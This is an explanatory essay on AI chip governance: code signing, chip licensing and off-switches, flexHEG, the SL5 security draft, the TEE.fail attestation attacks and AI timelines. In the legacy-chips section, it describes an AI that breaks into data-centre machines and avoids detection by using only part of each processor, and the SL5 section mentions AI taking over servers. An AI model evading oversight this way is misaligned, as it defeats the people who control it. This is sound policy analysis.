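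Microsoft ran into the same risk with BlackLotus, malware that takes over a PC before Windows starts. To block it, the company had to revoke its own older boot managers. In May 2023, it planned to enforce the revocations on all Windows devices in the first quarter of 2024 (Microsoft, 2023). But recovery disks and backups that contained an old boot manager would also have stopped working, and Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft's Secure Boot BlackLotus Patching To Extend into 2024* (2023) reported that Microsoft couldn't revoke every faulty version. In June 2024, an editor's note added to a Microsoft post by Ogbuanya (2024) described the timeline as "currently under evaluation". After the July 2025 updates, more than a year past the original deadline, Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* still left each owner to decide whether to apply the revocations.

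### What happened when the certificates expired

Expiry dates look like a way to end approvals without having to send out a list of withdrawn approvals. Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates expired in 2026, which showed how PCs treat such dates.

The certificate for Microsoft's key exchange key expired on 24 June, the one for outside boot software on 27 June, and the one for Windows itself on 19 October. Computers kept starting because PC firmware generally ignores the date. For the same reason, expiry wouldn't have blocked the 11 faulty shims. The Hacker News (2026) reported ESET's warning that boot loaders signed with an expired certificate still run unless someone revokes them.

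An old PC without the 2023 replacement certificates can no longer be updated to block new threats to its start-up software. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that it still gets ordinary Windows updates, but no new revocations or repairs for that software. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) says this is because the old key could no longer sign changes to the deny list after 24 June.

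Microsoft had been replacing the certificates since 2024. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) quoted a Microsoft director who called this one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the Windows world, spanning millions of device configurations. The work was unfinished when the first deadline passed, and in July Microsoft said it would keep installing certificates over the coming months. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026) reported that the company had paused the update on some models with known faults.

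Some owners had trouble even with the official instructions. Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) reports that an administrator with more than 7,000 HP computers told Microsoft and HP engineers that the update made his test machines require their disk recovery keys. BitLocker requires a recovery key when it can't unlock its ordinary key, which is sealed to the start-up measurements. Even a legitimate change to those measurements can cause this. On one model, going back to older firmware solved the problem. Some machines will never get the firmware they need. Kundu's *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired* lists Dell computers whose support ended before 2026 and HP models from 2018 and earlier.

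There was no mass failure. By the last deadline, Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* still told readers that their computers would start normally. Microsoft and the PC makers had accepted somewhat weaker security to keep old machines working, which makes sense for home computers.

For a machine that could run dangerous AI, it may be better to make the opposite choice and let approvals lapse unless the approver renews them. But if a cyberattack, a strike or a long dispute between its members kept the approver from renewing them, harmless machines could stop too, including any that hospitals relied on.

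### When the approver is the problem

Revocation can be fast where one company controls the whole system. In January 2019 Apple discovered that Facebook had used a certificate meant for internal employee apps to give the public an app that collected data about how they used their phones. Apple revoked the certificate, and Facebook's internal apps stopped working on its employees' iPhones for about a day. Few companies could do this to Facebook. Apple had good reason to act, but a company with this power could act just as quickly for a bad reason.

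Governments can put pressure on the companies that approve code. In September 2021, as a Russian parliamentary election began, Apple and Google removed from their app stores a tactical-voting app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russian officials had reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. Android users could still install the app from elsewhere, but iPhone users who didn't already have it had no ordinary way to get it.

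An approver can also use its power against competitors. In March 2024 Apple closed the developer account that the games company Epic needed to open a rival app store in Europe, saying that it couldn't trust Epic to keep its agreements. Apple restored the account two days later, after EU officials began asking questions. So a regulator can restrain a company that abuses this power. If the state is the approver, the restraint has to come from courts, elections or other states.

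In 2002 and 2003, critics mostly predicted what companies might do with such power, and these cases show companies and governments using it. Other approvers may behave differently, and some safeguards are available. A public log could record refusals and revocations as well as approvals, so nobody could ban a program in secret. The rules could let the approver block programs only for stated physical dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, and give developers a right of appeal. If the approver has to act within minutes, though, developers could appeal only afterwards. Spreading the keys across rival countries would also make it harder for one government to threaten enough holders.

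### Would rules for AI chips spread to everything else?

Supporters of controls on AI chips answer that the controls don't require approving everybody's software. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, in which the United States and China would jointly limit AI development. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the plan's rules on chips.

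Under those rules, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Anyone reselling the chips would need permission. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts about their work and have to be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run. Eventually either country could halt the chips at any time, though Alexander notes that the technology may not be ready and that cruder switches might be needed at first. In the terms used above, this would be a two-of-two arrangement. It would prevent either government from secretly racing ahead, but it would also let either one stop the machines for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute.

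Alexander compares this to the US rules for medicines like Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and pass inspections, and pharmacists record each sale in a database. As a psychiatrist, he finds the paperwork infuriating and has seen patients miss prescriptions because of it, but a month's supply costs $14, and most people never notice the system. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory annoyance and raise prices by a few percent. He adds that in January 2026 the US government required chip makers to check their customers' identities, and hardly anyone called it tyranny.

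The comparison works well for registration and inspection, but less well for the power to halt the chips, because nobody can disable a pill after a pharmacy has sold it.

The plan would restrict liberty, and Alexander doesn't claim otherwise. It would ban training new open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) after 2030. It tries to make up for this by requiring companies to publish their research, so that firms in other countries could build comparable models. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the publishing requirement.

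His readers argued mostly about home computers. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs about $40,000, and Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model without such chips. So the plan doesn't need to restrict Ana's laptop today. But if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its present level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, the plan suggests capping production, redesigning consumer chips so that people can't train AI on them, or both. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that he feared exactly this redesign, because it would put a lock on his own computer that he couldn't remove.

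Another reader predicted that wherever the government drew the line, chip makers would design a product just below it, that product would become the cheapest way to train AI, and regulators would have to widen the rule. Someone had pointed out that the law often draws arbitrary lines, such as the US limit on rodent hairs in apple butter, and the reader answered that nobody makes money by selling apple butter with more hair in it.

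After the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers. A year later the government tightened the rules to cover those chips too, and the new limits also covered a consumer product, Nvidia's most powerful gaming card, the RTX 4090. This supports the concern that restrictions come under pressure to expand, but these rules applied only to exports. Americans could still buy the card and run what they liked on it, and ordinary laptops were far below the limits.

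How far chip rules spread therefore depends a good deal on how much hardware it takes to build a dangerous AI. As long as it takes a data centre, a government can inspect a limited number of buildings and ignore everyone else. If better algorithms made a few gaming computers enough, the government would have to either let people train such systems at home or start approving what runs on home computers, and the comparison with Xanax factories would no longer hold.

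## Can the check be built into AI chips instead?

As long as training a leading AI model requires a data centre, a rule about what may run could apply to the chips in data centres and exempt ordinary computers. Most recent proposals take this approach, focusing on AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models.

Advanced AI chips are rare, and few companies can make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 2.5 of every million chips produced in 2023. Nvidia is the leading designer of these chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them and depends on equipment from a few suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands. A government that wanted a new feature in every advanced AI chip would therefore need only a few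 companies to cooperate.

The chips are also expensive and concentrated in a few places. A leading developer may train a model on more than 100,000 of them. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, and the building that houses them needs a power supply that is hard to hide. A $300 security component would add 1% to the price of each chip.

An accelerator does fewer kinds of work than a PC. It doesn't open Word documents or run the programs in web pages, so an approver would have to block fewer ways of running unapproved code. But researchers would still need to run new programs on it.

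### What accelerators already check

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features that such rules would need. One is secure boot, which lets an accelerator run only firmware that its maker has signed. The firmware then controls much of what the chip does.

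This check covers only the maker's own code. Once the firmware is running, the accelerator runs any program the customer sends it. If Ana rented an accelerator and wrote a new training program, she could run it without anyone's signature.

Some accelerators also offer confidential computing, which extends a trusted execution environment to the AI chip and lets the chip attest to its identity and firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can help two organisations that don't trust each other. Suppose a company has a secret model and a government has secret test questions. Both read the code of a small testing program, then send it their encrypted data. The hardware unlocks the data only for that program, which returns a signed result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential testing with the AI company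 Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

Baker and colleagues would also have the chips sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. Because a developer could leave out an incriminating certificate, the firmware would have to produce one for every job and prevent the developer from deleting it. This safeguard exists only as a design, and it is also hard for firmware to recognise a model's weights if the developer has disguised them.

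The chip's vendor now approves the firmware. This may suit an American regulator, but China is unlikely to rely on Nvidia to check American laboratories, or the United States on Huawei to check Chinese ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that revoking cryptographic keys could transfer the vendor's authority to a chosen verifier, so that the chips would accept the verifier's signature instead of the vendor's.

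The new approver would have to examine every firmware update, including urgent security repairs, and would probably need the source code to do so. The vendor could have designed the chip with another way in that would still work after the key was changed, so the approver would also need some way to establish that it had not.

### A licence that runs out

Revoking a bad approval works only if the revocation reaches the machine, and the owner of a smuggled chip can keep it offline. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed offline licensing, in which a chip stops working, or slows down, unless it keeps receiving new licences.

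O’Gara and colleagues describe three parts. The licence is a signed message that permits a certain amount of work, a meter counts the work, and a throttle restricts the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, energy or data moved to and from memory. A simple choice is clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. For a chip with 1.5 billion cycles a second, a 30-day licence would cover:

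1.5 × 10⁹ cycles per second × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles

CNAS proposed that the manufacturer or a regulator renew the licences. Either could refuse if the owner had acquired the chip in breach of export rules or would not take part in a legally required inspection. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* also favours chips that need regularly renewed permission.

The hardware researcher James Petrie worked out how to do this with firmware in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024). The chip checks each licence's signature, so the owner can't forge one. Each licence names a single chip, so the owner can't copy it to another, and carries a serial number, so the chip will reject a licence it has already used. Petrie thought existing chips with certain fairly common security features might support the scheme within a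 year.

Intel's On Demand service already does something similar, selling customers licences that unlock functions in processors they own. This shows that a chip can enforce a licence in ordinary commercial use, but it is weak evidence that the lock is secure, because a customer who wants a few extra functions has little reason to spend millions of dollars breaking it.

Someone who licenses a chip decides whether to trust its owner, without judging each program as a code approver must. A licensed chip would run a model that designs medicines or one that attacks computer networks, and its meter would count the same kind of cycles for both.

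A regulator could connect the two decisions by renewing a chip's licence only after seeing certificates for the jobs it had done. Baker and colleagues describe this as one way to prevent chips from doing forbidden work. But the regulator would judge the jobs only after they had run, so with 30-day licences a developer could break the rules for up to a month before the chips stopped. Daily licences would shorten the delay, but a long outage at the licensing office would then stop every chip within about a day.

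Licensing doesn't have to give a foreign verifier a veto. In another arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, a country would issue licences to its own chips from a small set of machines, and the verifier would watch everything those machines sent. The verifier would learn how many chips were running but couldn't switch them off.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Firmware licensing relies on a few parts of the chip, so an attacker who defeats one of them may defeat the whole scheme. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each accelerator. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right, and stops when its licence expires. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

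The toy signature scheme from the first section shows how one block works. The regulator's secret key is 7, and its public key is the pair 33 and 3. The manufacturer builds the public key into the block's wiring, where software can't change it. Suppose each licence permits 1,000 operations.

| Step | What happens | Operations left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chip powers on, and the block does nothing | 0 |
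| 2 | The block generates a random number (a nonce), 8, and the owner sends it to the regulator | 0 |
| 3 | The regulator computes 8⁷ = 2,097,152 = 63,550 × 33 + 2 and returns the licence, 2 | 0 |
| 4 | The block computes 2³ = 8, which matches its nonce | 1,000 |
| 5 | The block works, and each operation uses up one unit | 999, 998, ... |
| 6 | The allowance runs out, and the block stops and generates a new nonce, 5 | 0 |
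| 7 | The owner tries the old licence, but 2³ is still 8, so the block rejects it | 0 |

The block needs no clock or internet connection, and it stores no secret that a thief could extract. But every restart sets the allowance to zero, so a data centre that lost power would need new licences for all its chips before it could resume work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. The chips could then keep working during a broken connection, but not if the power failed at the same time.

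The scheme would fail if nonces repeated, because old licences would work again. Petrie's real nonces have 128 random bits. To estimate the risk of a repeat, he assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹² past licences

There are 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the chance that a new one matches any of those licences is:

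(3.65 × 10¹²) ÷ (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²⁶

Petrie's paper gives 36 × 10¹² licences and a chance of a match of about 10⁻²⁵, both ten times higher than its factors produce. His figures would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error makes no practical difference, because even at a billion nonces a second, a block would take about three billion years on average to produce a match.

The quality of the random numbers matters much more. If a hidden flaw left only 40 of the 128 bits unpredictable on every chip, only about 1.1 × 10¹² nonces would be possible. That is fewer than the number of past licences, so most new nonces would match an old one. Petrie therefore suggests combining several sources of randomness and giving some blocks a permanent counter instead of random numbers.

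The blocks would take up little space. Petrie puts each at about 40,000 transistors, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 = 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the chip

Thousands of copies help only if an intruder has to attack each one separately. A mistake in a shared design would affect every copy, so Petrie would mix several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. Anyone who stole the regulator's secret key could license every chip that accepted it. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie proposes backing up the key, dividing control of it among several parties, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

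Nvidia opposes building off-switches into chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged back doors in a chip it sold there. A week later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. Dividing the key to such a control among several parties would reduce this danger but not remove it.

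### A processor that applies the rules

Petrie's blocks can stop a chip but can't detect what it is doing. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would add a separate computer to examine the chip's work. An early outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that nobody be able to get around the check without permanently disabling the device, and that the people in charge be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

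*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a fuller design, in which a guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside it. This processor can read the data and instructions passing in either direction, and can encrypt and sign what comes out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys and could also destroy the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses.

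Suppose the rule is that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations unless it has passed a safety test. No single chip can tell when a model reaches that limit. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, they reach it together after:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The guarantee processors have to exchange signed counts and add them up. The count must also stay with the weights if the developer pauses training and resumes it on other chips, or the developer could restart the count from zero. The processors could then report to an inspector that the total was below the limit without revealing the exact number or how the model works.

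The chip's owner could set the rules alone, or each change could require signatures from a group of countries. The processor could require regular updates, for example every three months, and block the accelerator if none arrived. Updates would let the approvers fix flaws and respond to new dangers, but each one could also add restrictions. An owner would therefore mostly be agreeing to the procedure for changing the rules.

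*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares several ways to install the system. Building it into the accelerator would give the best security but require the manufacturer's help and years of preparation. Engineers could add it to existing machines sooner, perhaps by replacing the network card through which the accelerator communicates with other servers, but an owner might find an added part easier to disconnect. New firmware would be quicker still, but it would have only the protection the chip already had.

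FlexHEG could be used to approve workloads as well as license chips, since its rules can refer to the program, the data or the finished model. But like the other checks, it can't determine whether a user looking for weaknesses in a computer system plans to repair or exploit them.

### Approved operations in an approved order

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a rule that AI chips may run only signed code. It sets out how a laboratory might protect its most capable models from theft by the world's best-equipped spy agencies. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from leading AI companies. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in a scale that RAND published in 2024.

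The draft would put every system with direct access to the protected weights in a "Weight Enclave", a network in a single building with no direct connection to the outside world. The accelerators there would have to check a signature on all code before running it. This includes the firmware and each operator, a small compiled routine for one step of the work, such as multiplying two tables of numbers.

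Signing each operator isn't enough, because an intruder might combine approved operators in a harmful way. Suppose a laboratory has approved three operators, and an ordinary job uses them along with the model's arithmetic:

- **Unlock** decrypts the model's weights inside the accelerator.
- **Copy** moves numbers from one part of its memory to another.
- **Export** sends numbers out to the server that controls the accelerator.

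In normal use, the accelerator unlocks the weights, calculates an answer, copies the answer to an output area and exports it. An intruder who controlled the server could steal the model by instructing the accelerator to unlock the weights, copy them to the output area and export them. Every signature would still be valid. Certified software modules have the same weakness.

An approver can't examine every possible combination. With only 20 operators, the number of sequences of five steps is:

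20⁵ = 3,200,000

Thiergart and colleagues describe two ways around this. The accelerator's firmware could accept operators only in a sequence the laboratory had approved. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, includes a check of this kind. Alternatively, engineers could fuse several operators into one routine so that the server couldn't rearrange them. They would then verify that the routine didn't leak data, either by itself or in combination with others. The second option needs less help from the chip maker but may make the laboratory's software more complicated. The draft leaves open whether either option would be practical for training and research.

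The laboratory would approve its own workloads, while the chip maker would sign the firmware. The rule would therefore hinder a spy, or an AI that had taken over a server, but wouldn't stop the laboratory from training whatever it liked. This version of the draft has no measures specifically against AI systems that work against their developers, though it notes that defences against spies would often help.

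The draft is meant to stop the most determined attackers, but it still allows some unapproved code because a laboratory needs somewhere to run new code quickly. It bans interactive programming inside the enclaves. Elsewhere on the laboratory's isolated network, AI models could write and run research experiments that no person had fully reviewed. Those experiments would run in confined machines without direct access to the protected weights.

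### When the attacker owns the chip

Chip makers designed confidential computing mainly for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider and worry about remote intruders and dishonest employees. A rule about dangerous AI also has to work against the data center's owner, who has plenty of time to take a server apart.

In October 2025, university researchers published physical attacks on the trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD server processors. One group's equipment cost about $50. Another group spent less than $1,000 on an attack called TEE.fail, which recovered the secret keys that up-to-date machines use to sign their attestations. Anyone with such a key could produce a false report that looked genuine. The TEE.fail group also showed that it could undermine attestations for Nvidia's AI chips, whose protection relied partly on the server's main processor.

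Intel and AMD replied that their products were not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and they did not promise a fix for machines already sold. Nvidia pointed to physical controls on access to the machines. Relying on those controls is reasonable for a cloud customer, who can choose a provider with guarded buildings, but it doesn't help a regulator who suspects the provider.

Designers of stricter systems have responded in several ways. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control its own memory protection without relying on the main processor, which they say Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't yet do. They also want tamper protection to cover the chip's cores and memory as well as its keys. Baker and colleagues would accept hardware that reveals tampering without preventing it, if inspectors could check random samples. Most of Petrie's blocks hold no secret key, so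 they avoid the weakness that TEE.fail exposed, though their owner could still try to alter the circuits.

Sealed enclosures exist for smaller security devices, but an accelerator uses hundreds of watts, and the heat has to escape without leaving a way in. O’Gara and colleagues also point out that false alarms could interrupt training. Suppose each enclosure raises one false alarm every ten years. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that means:

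100,000 ÷ 10 = 10,000 false alarms a year, or about 27 a day

If there were 10,000 alarms a year (an invented figure) and each destroyed a $30,000 chip, the losses would come to $300 million a year. To avoid such losses, an operator might prefer an enclosure that erases its keys and waits for an inspector.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the protections in current and next-generation AI chips will be robust. Buyers want speed, extra security can delay a product, and chip makers seldom ask leading outside laboratories to attack their designs. Some products have become more secure, however. People used to bypass the iPhone's start-up checks routinely, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for several years.

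### What exists, and what it might cost

The designs are at very different stages:

| Design | What must the chip have before it works? | Does anyone approve the program? | How developed is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and attestation | Firmware with the maker's signature | No | On sale |
| Renewable licence | An unexpired licence | Only if renewal depends on records of past work | Intel sells licences for processor features; the version for controlling AI is a design |
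| Embedded off-switch | Fresh licences for thousands of blocks | No, though Petrie suggests it as a later addition | A design on paper |
| FlexHEG | Approval from the guarantee processor | It can be one of the rules | A detailed design that could adapt some existing parts |
| SL5 code rule | A valid signature on every operator, and possibly an approved order | Yes, the laboratory | A draft requirement; research designs cover parts of it |

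CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the existing features secure enough. Cost estimates are scarcer. Petrie's 0.5% is a share of the chip's area and leaves out design, testing and the licensing service. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra cost for flexHEG of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with support from the highest levels. On a $30,000 chip, that is $300 to $6,000.

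A mistake could cost far more, because most flaws in a chip's circuits can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chip makers also have little reason to pay for a feature that restricts their customers. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) suggested exempting chips with a defined set of security features from new export restrictions, which would give makers a larger market in return.

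Governments might get some of the same benefit without locking the chips at all. Baker and colleagues describe separate devices that could record a sample of the traffic between accelerators or measure their power use, and both sides could inspect these devices more easily than a complex AI chip. Inspectors could also repeat random segments of a training run to see whether they got the results the developer had declared. If each segment had a 1% chance of selection and a developer had falsified 500 of them, the chance that inspectors would miss them all is:

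0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

This assumes that repeating a false segment would expose it, and Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might find ways to fake a convincing record. The devices would only detect forbidden work, so somebody would still have to stop it. Detection may be enough between governments that can retaliate against each other, but it is a poor defence against a group that doesn't care about being caught.

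The checks that governments could start soonest rely on people. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, none of which requires a new chip. A large training project employs many people who might report a violation. How well this works would depend on how many of them knew about the violation and how loyal they were to their employer. A laboratory that had automated most of its research would have fewer employees who could be interviewed or report a violation.

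## Could any of this be in place before advanced AI?

The TPM, the chip that records what a PC loads at start-up, took 20 years to go from a specification to a requirement. The first version of the trusted-computing standard came out in July 2001. Microsoft began requiring a TPM in new models of Windows PC in 2016, and Windows 11, released in October 2021, was the first version that officially required one for installation. The TPM doesn't block programs, and a rule that did would probably meet more resistance.

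The old machines also stayed in use. In November 2025, a month after Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10, Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, estimated that about 500 million PCs were too old for Windows 11 and that another 500 million could run it but their owners hadn't switched.

Nobody was in a hurry for most of those years, and some checks have spread much faster. Google's Android developer rule took 13 months from announcement to first enforcement, because Google could add the check to existing phones with an update. The delay depends heavily on whether a check needs new hardware.

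The estimates for AI chips follow the same pattern. Petrie thought firmware licences might work on some existing chips within a year, while CNAS estimated that making existing security features strong enough would take 18 months to four years. New circuits could take longer. Nvidia releases a new or improved accelerator about once a year, but its engineers start work on each one years before it ships, so a circuit proposed today would probably miss the products planned for 2027 and 2028.

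In the 2023 interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim, who studies how governments could control AI through the chips it needs, warned against optimism about hardware. He said that policymakers love hardware because they assume it will just work, but that the iPhone took years to become as secure as it is. He wanted to reuse existing mechanisms wherever possible.

### What the forecasters are forecasting

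Whether four years is soon enough depends on what counts as advanced AI, and the best-known forecasts define it differently.

The AI Futures Project, which published Plan A, forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a 50% chance of this happening by about 2028, and Eli Lifland estimated a 50% chance by about 2030.

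In late July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To qualify as weakly general, a system must pass for human in a typed conversation, do well on a school maths exam and a language test, and learn an old video game. To qualify as the first general AI system, it must pass for human in a longer and harder conversation and also assemble a complicated model car, which requires a robot.

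The Forecasting Research Institute uses a higher threshold, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its median expert gave an 80% chance that such AI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, was 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

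| Around | What could be ready if work began in December 2026 | What forecasters expect |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Petrie's firmware licences, on some existing chips | None of these medians is this early |
| 2028 | Stronger security features in AI chips, on CNAS's shortest estimate | Kokotajlo's automated coder; Metaculus's weakly general AI |
| 2030 | The same features, on CNAS's longest estimate | Lifland's automated coder |
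| 2032 | New chips would have had time to displace most old ones | Metaculus's general AI, with a robot |
| 2047–2050 | A check in every PC, if it took as long as the TPM | The Forecasting Research Institute's AI |

The forecast in the last row would leave time for almost any of these measures, while Kokotajlo's date would leave time for firmware and perhaps not much else. An AI that is dangerous in only one field, such as breaking into computers, needn't meet any of these definitions, so it could arrive before any AI that does.

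### The chips already sold

Suppose every AI chip sold from today had a perfect check built in. The older chips would still have none. If the world's total AI computing power grows by a factor g each year, and nobody throws old chips away, their share of the total after n years is:

share = g⁻ⁿ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (2026) that total capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 and had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Growth may slow if chip factories and power stations can't keep up, so the table includes a lower rate.

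| Years after the change | Old chips' share if g = 2.5 | Old chips' share if g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 16% | 9% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.8% |

If new chips began carrying the check at the end of 2030, they would provide 84–91% of all AI computing power two years later. The check would spread much faster than it did in PCs, because sales of AI chips, unlike those of PCs, multiply every year.

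A falling share is reassuring if the danger comes only from whoever has the most computing power. But the old chips don't get any weaker when somebody builds new ones. In training, an H100 typically manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. To perform 10²⁴ operations, 1,000 of them would need:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

That is about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The chips Epoch counted could form 15,000 groups of 1,000.

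Better algorithms also let each old chip accomplish more. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had been falling by roughly a factor of three each year. If that continued, the job that takes 1,000 chips today would take far fewer after three years:

1,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 37 chips

Over three years, the old chips could fall to 2.8% of the total while the number of chips needed for a particular dangerous model fell by 96%. The second figure assumes that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year, which is uncertain and may not apply to every ability. Even at half that rate, an exemption for old chips would become more dangerous each year until the chips wore out.

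The introduction to Heim's interview estimated that it would take "a decade or two" before a home computer could train a model that had once needed a supercomputer. Heim expected large companies and governments to have much better models by then and to use them for defence. He and his interviewer found that prospect more terrifying than reassuring, because the defending systems would have to act too fast for people to supervise them.

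Old machines could also host an AI that had broken into them. Heim thought data-centre operators would probably notice, since they keep most of their processors busy and an intruder's program would delay work that users were waiting for. He acknowledged that criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency have learned to avoid detection by using only part of a victim's processor. An AI that used only a fifth of the capacity of each of many machines might also go unnoticed for quite a while.

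### Chips and models outside the rule

A rule for data-centre accelerators wouldn't cover consumer graphics cards, which do the same arithmetic. Today's consumer cards have less memory and lack the fast connections that make thousands of chips useful for training one large model. They are much better suited to running a finished model, and people already use them for that.

Chip smuggling is a bigger problem for rules that rely on inspecting buildings than for a check inside the chip, because the check would travel with the chip. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes a senator's office as saying that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks had each handled transactions of more than $100 million. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel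 passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Huawei designs its own AI chips and has them made in China, so an American rule couldn't require them to include the check. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. These chips are slower than Nvidia's best, but a check that covers only American designs would give Chinese buyers another reason to prefer Huawei's.

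A new rule about training would not affect open-weight models that people have already copied. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone has been able to download since August 2025, runs on a single accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. If somebody discovered a dangerous use for such a model, new chips could block it by its hash, but old chips would still run it. New chips that used a deny list would also run it if the owner altered the weights slightly, because that would change the hash.

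### What Congress is about to require

The United States is close to requiring checks on where exported AI chips are, though not on what they run. House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last senator whose agreement was needed had accepted the act's inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

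The Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect when an advanced chip has gone to a country such as China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, statements from companies, and location signals.

Location signals rely on timing. As in attestation, a server sends the chip a random number and gets it back signed, but here the server is at a known place and measures the delay. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply takes 0.32 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

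0.32 × 200 ÷ 2 = 32 kilometres, or about 20 miles

An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the reply can't travel faster than light. The scheme therefore works as long as the signing key stays inside the chip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore.

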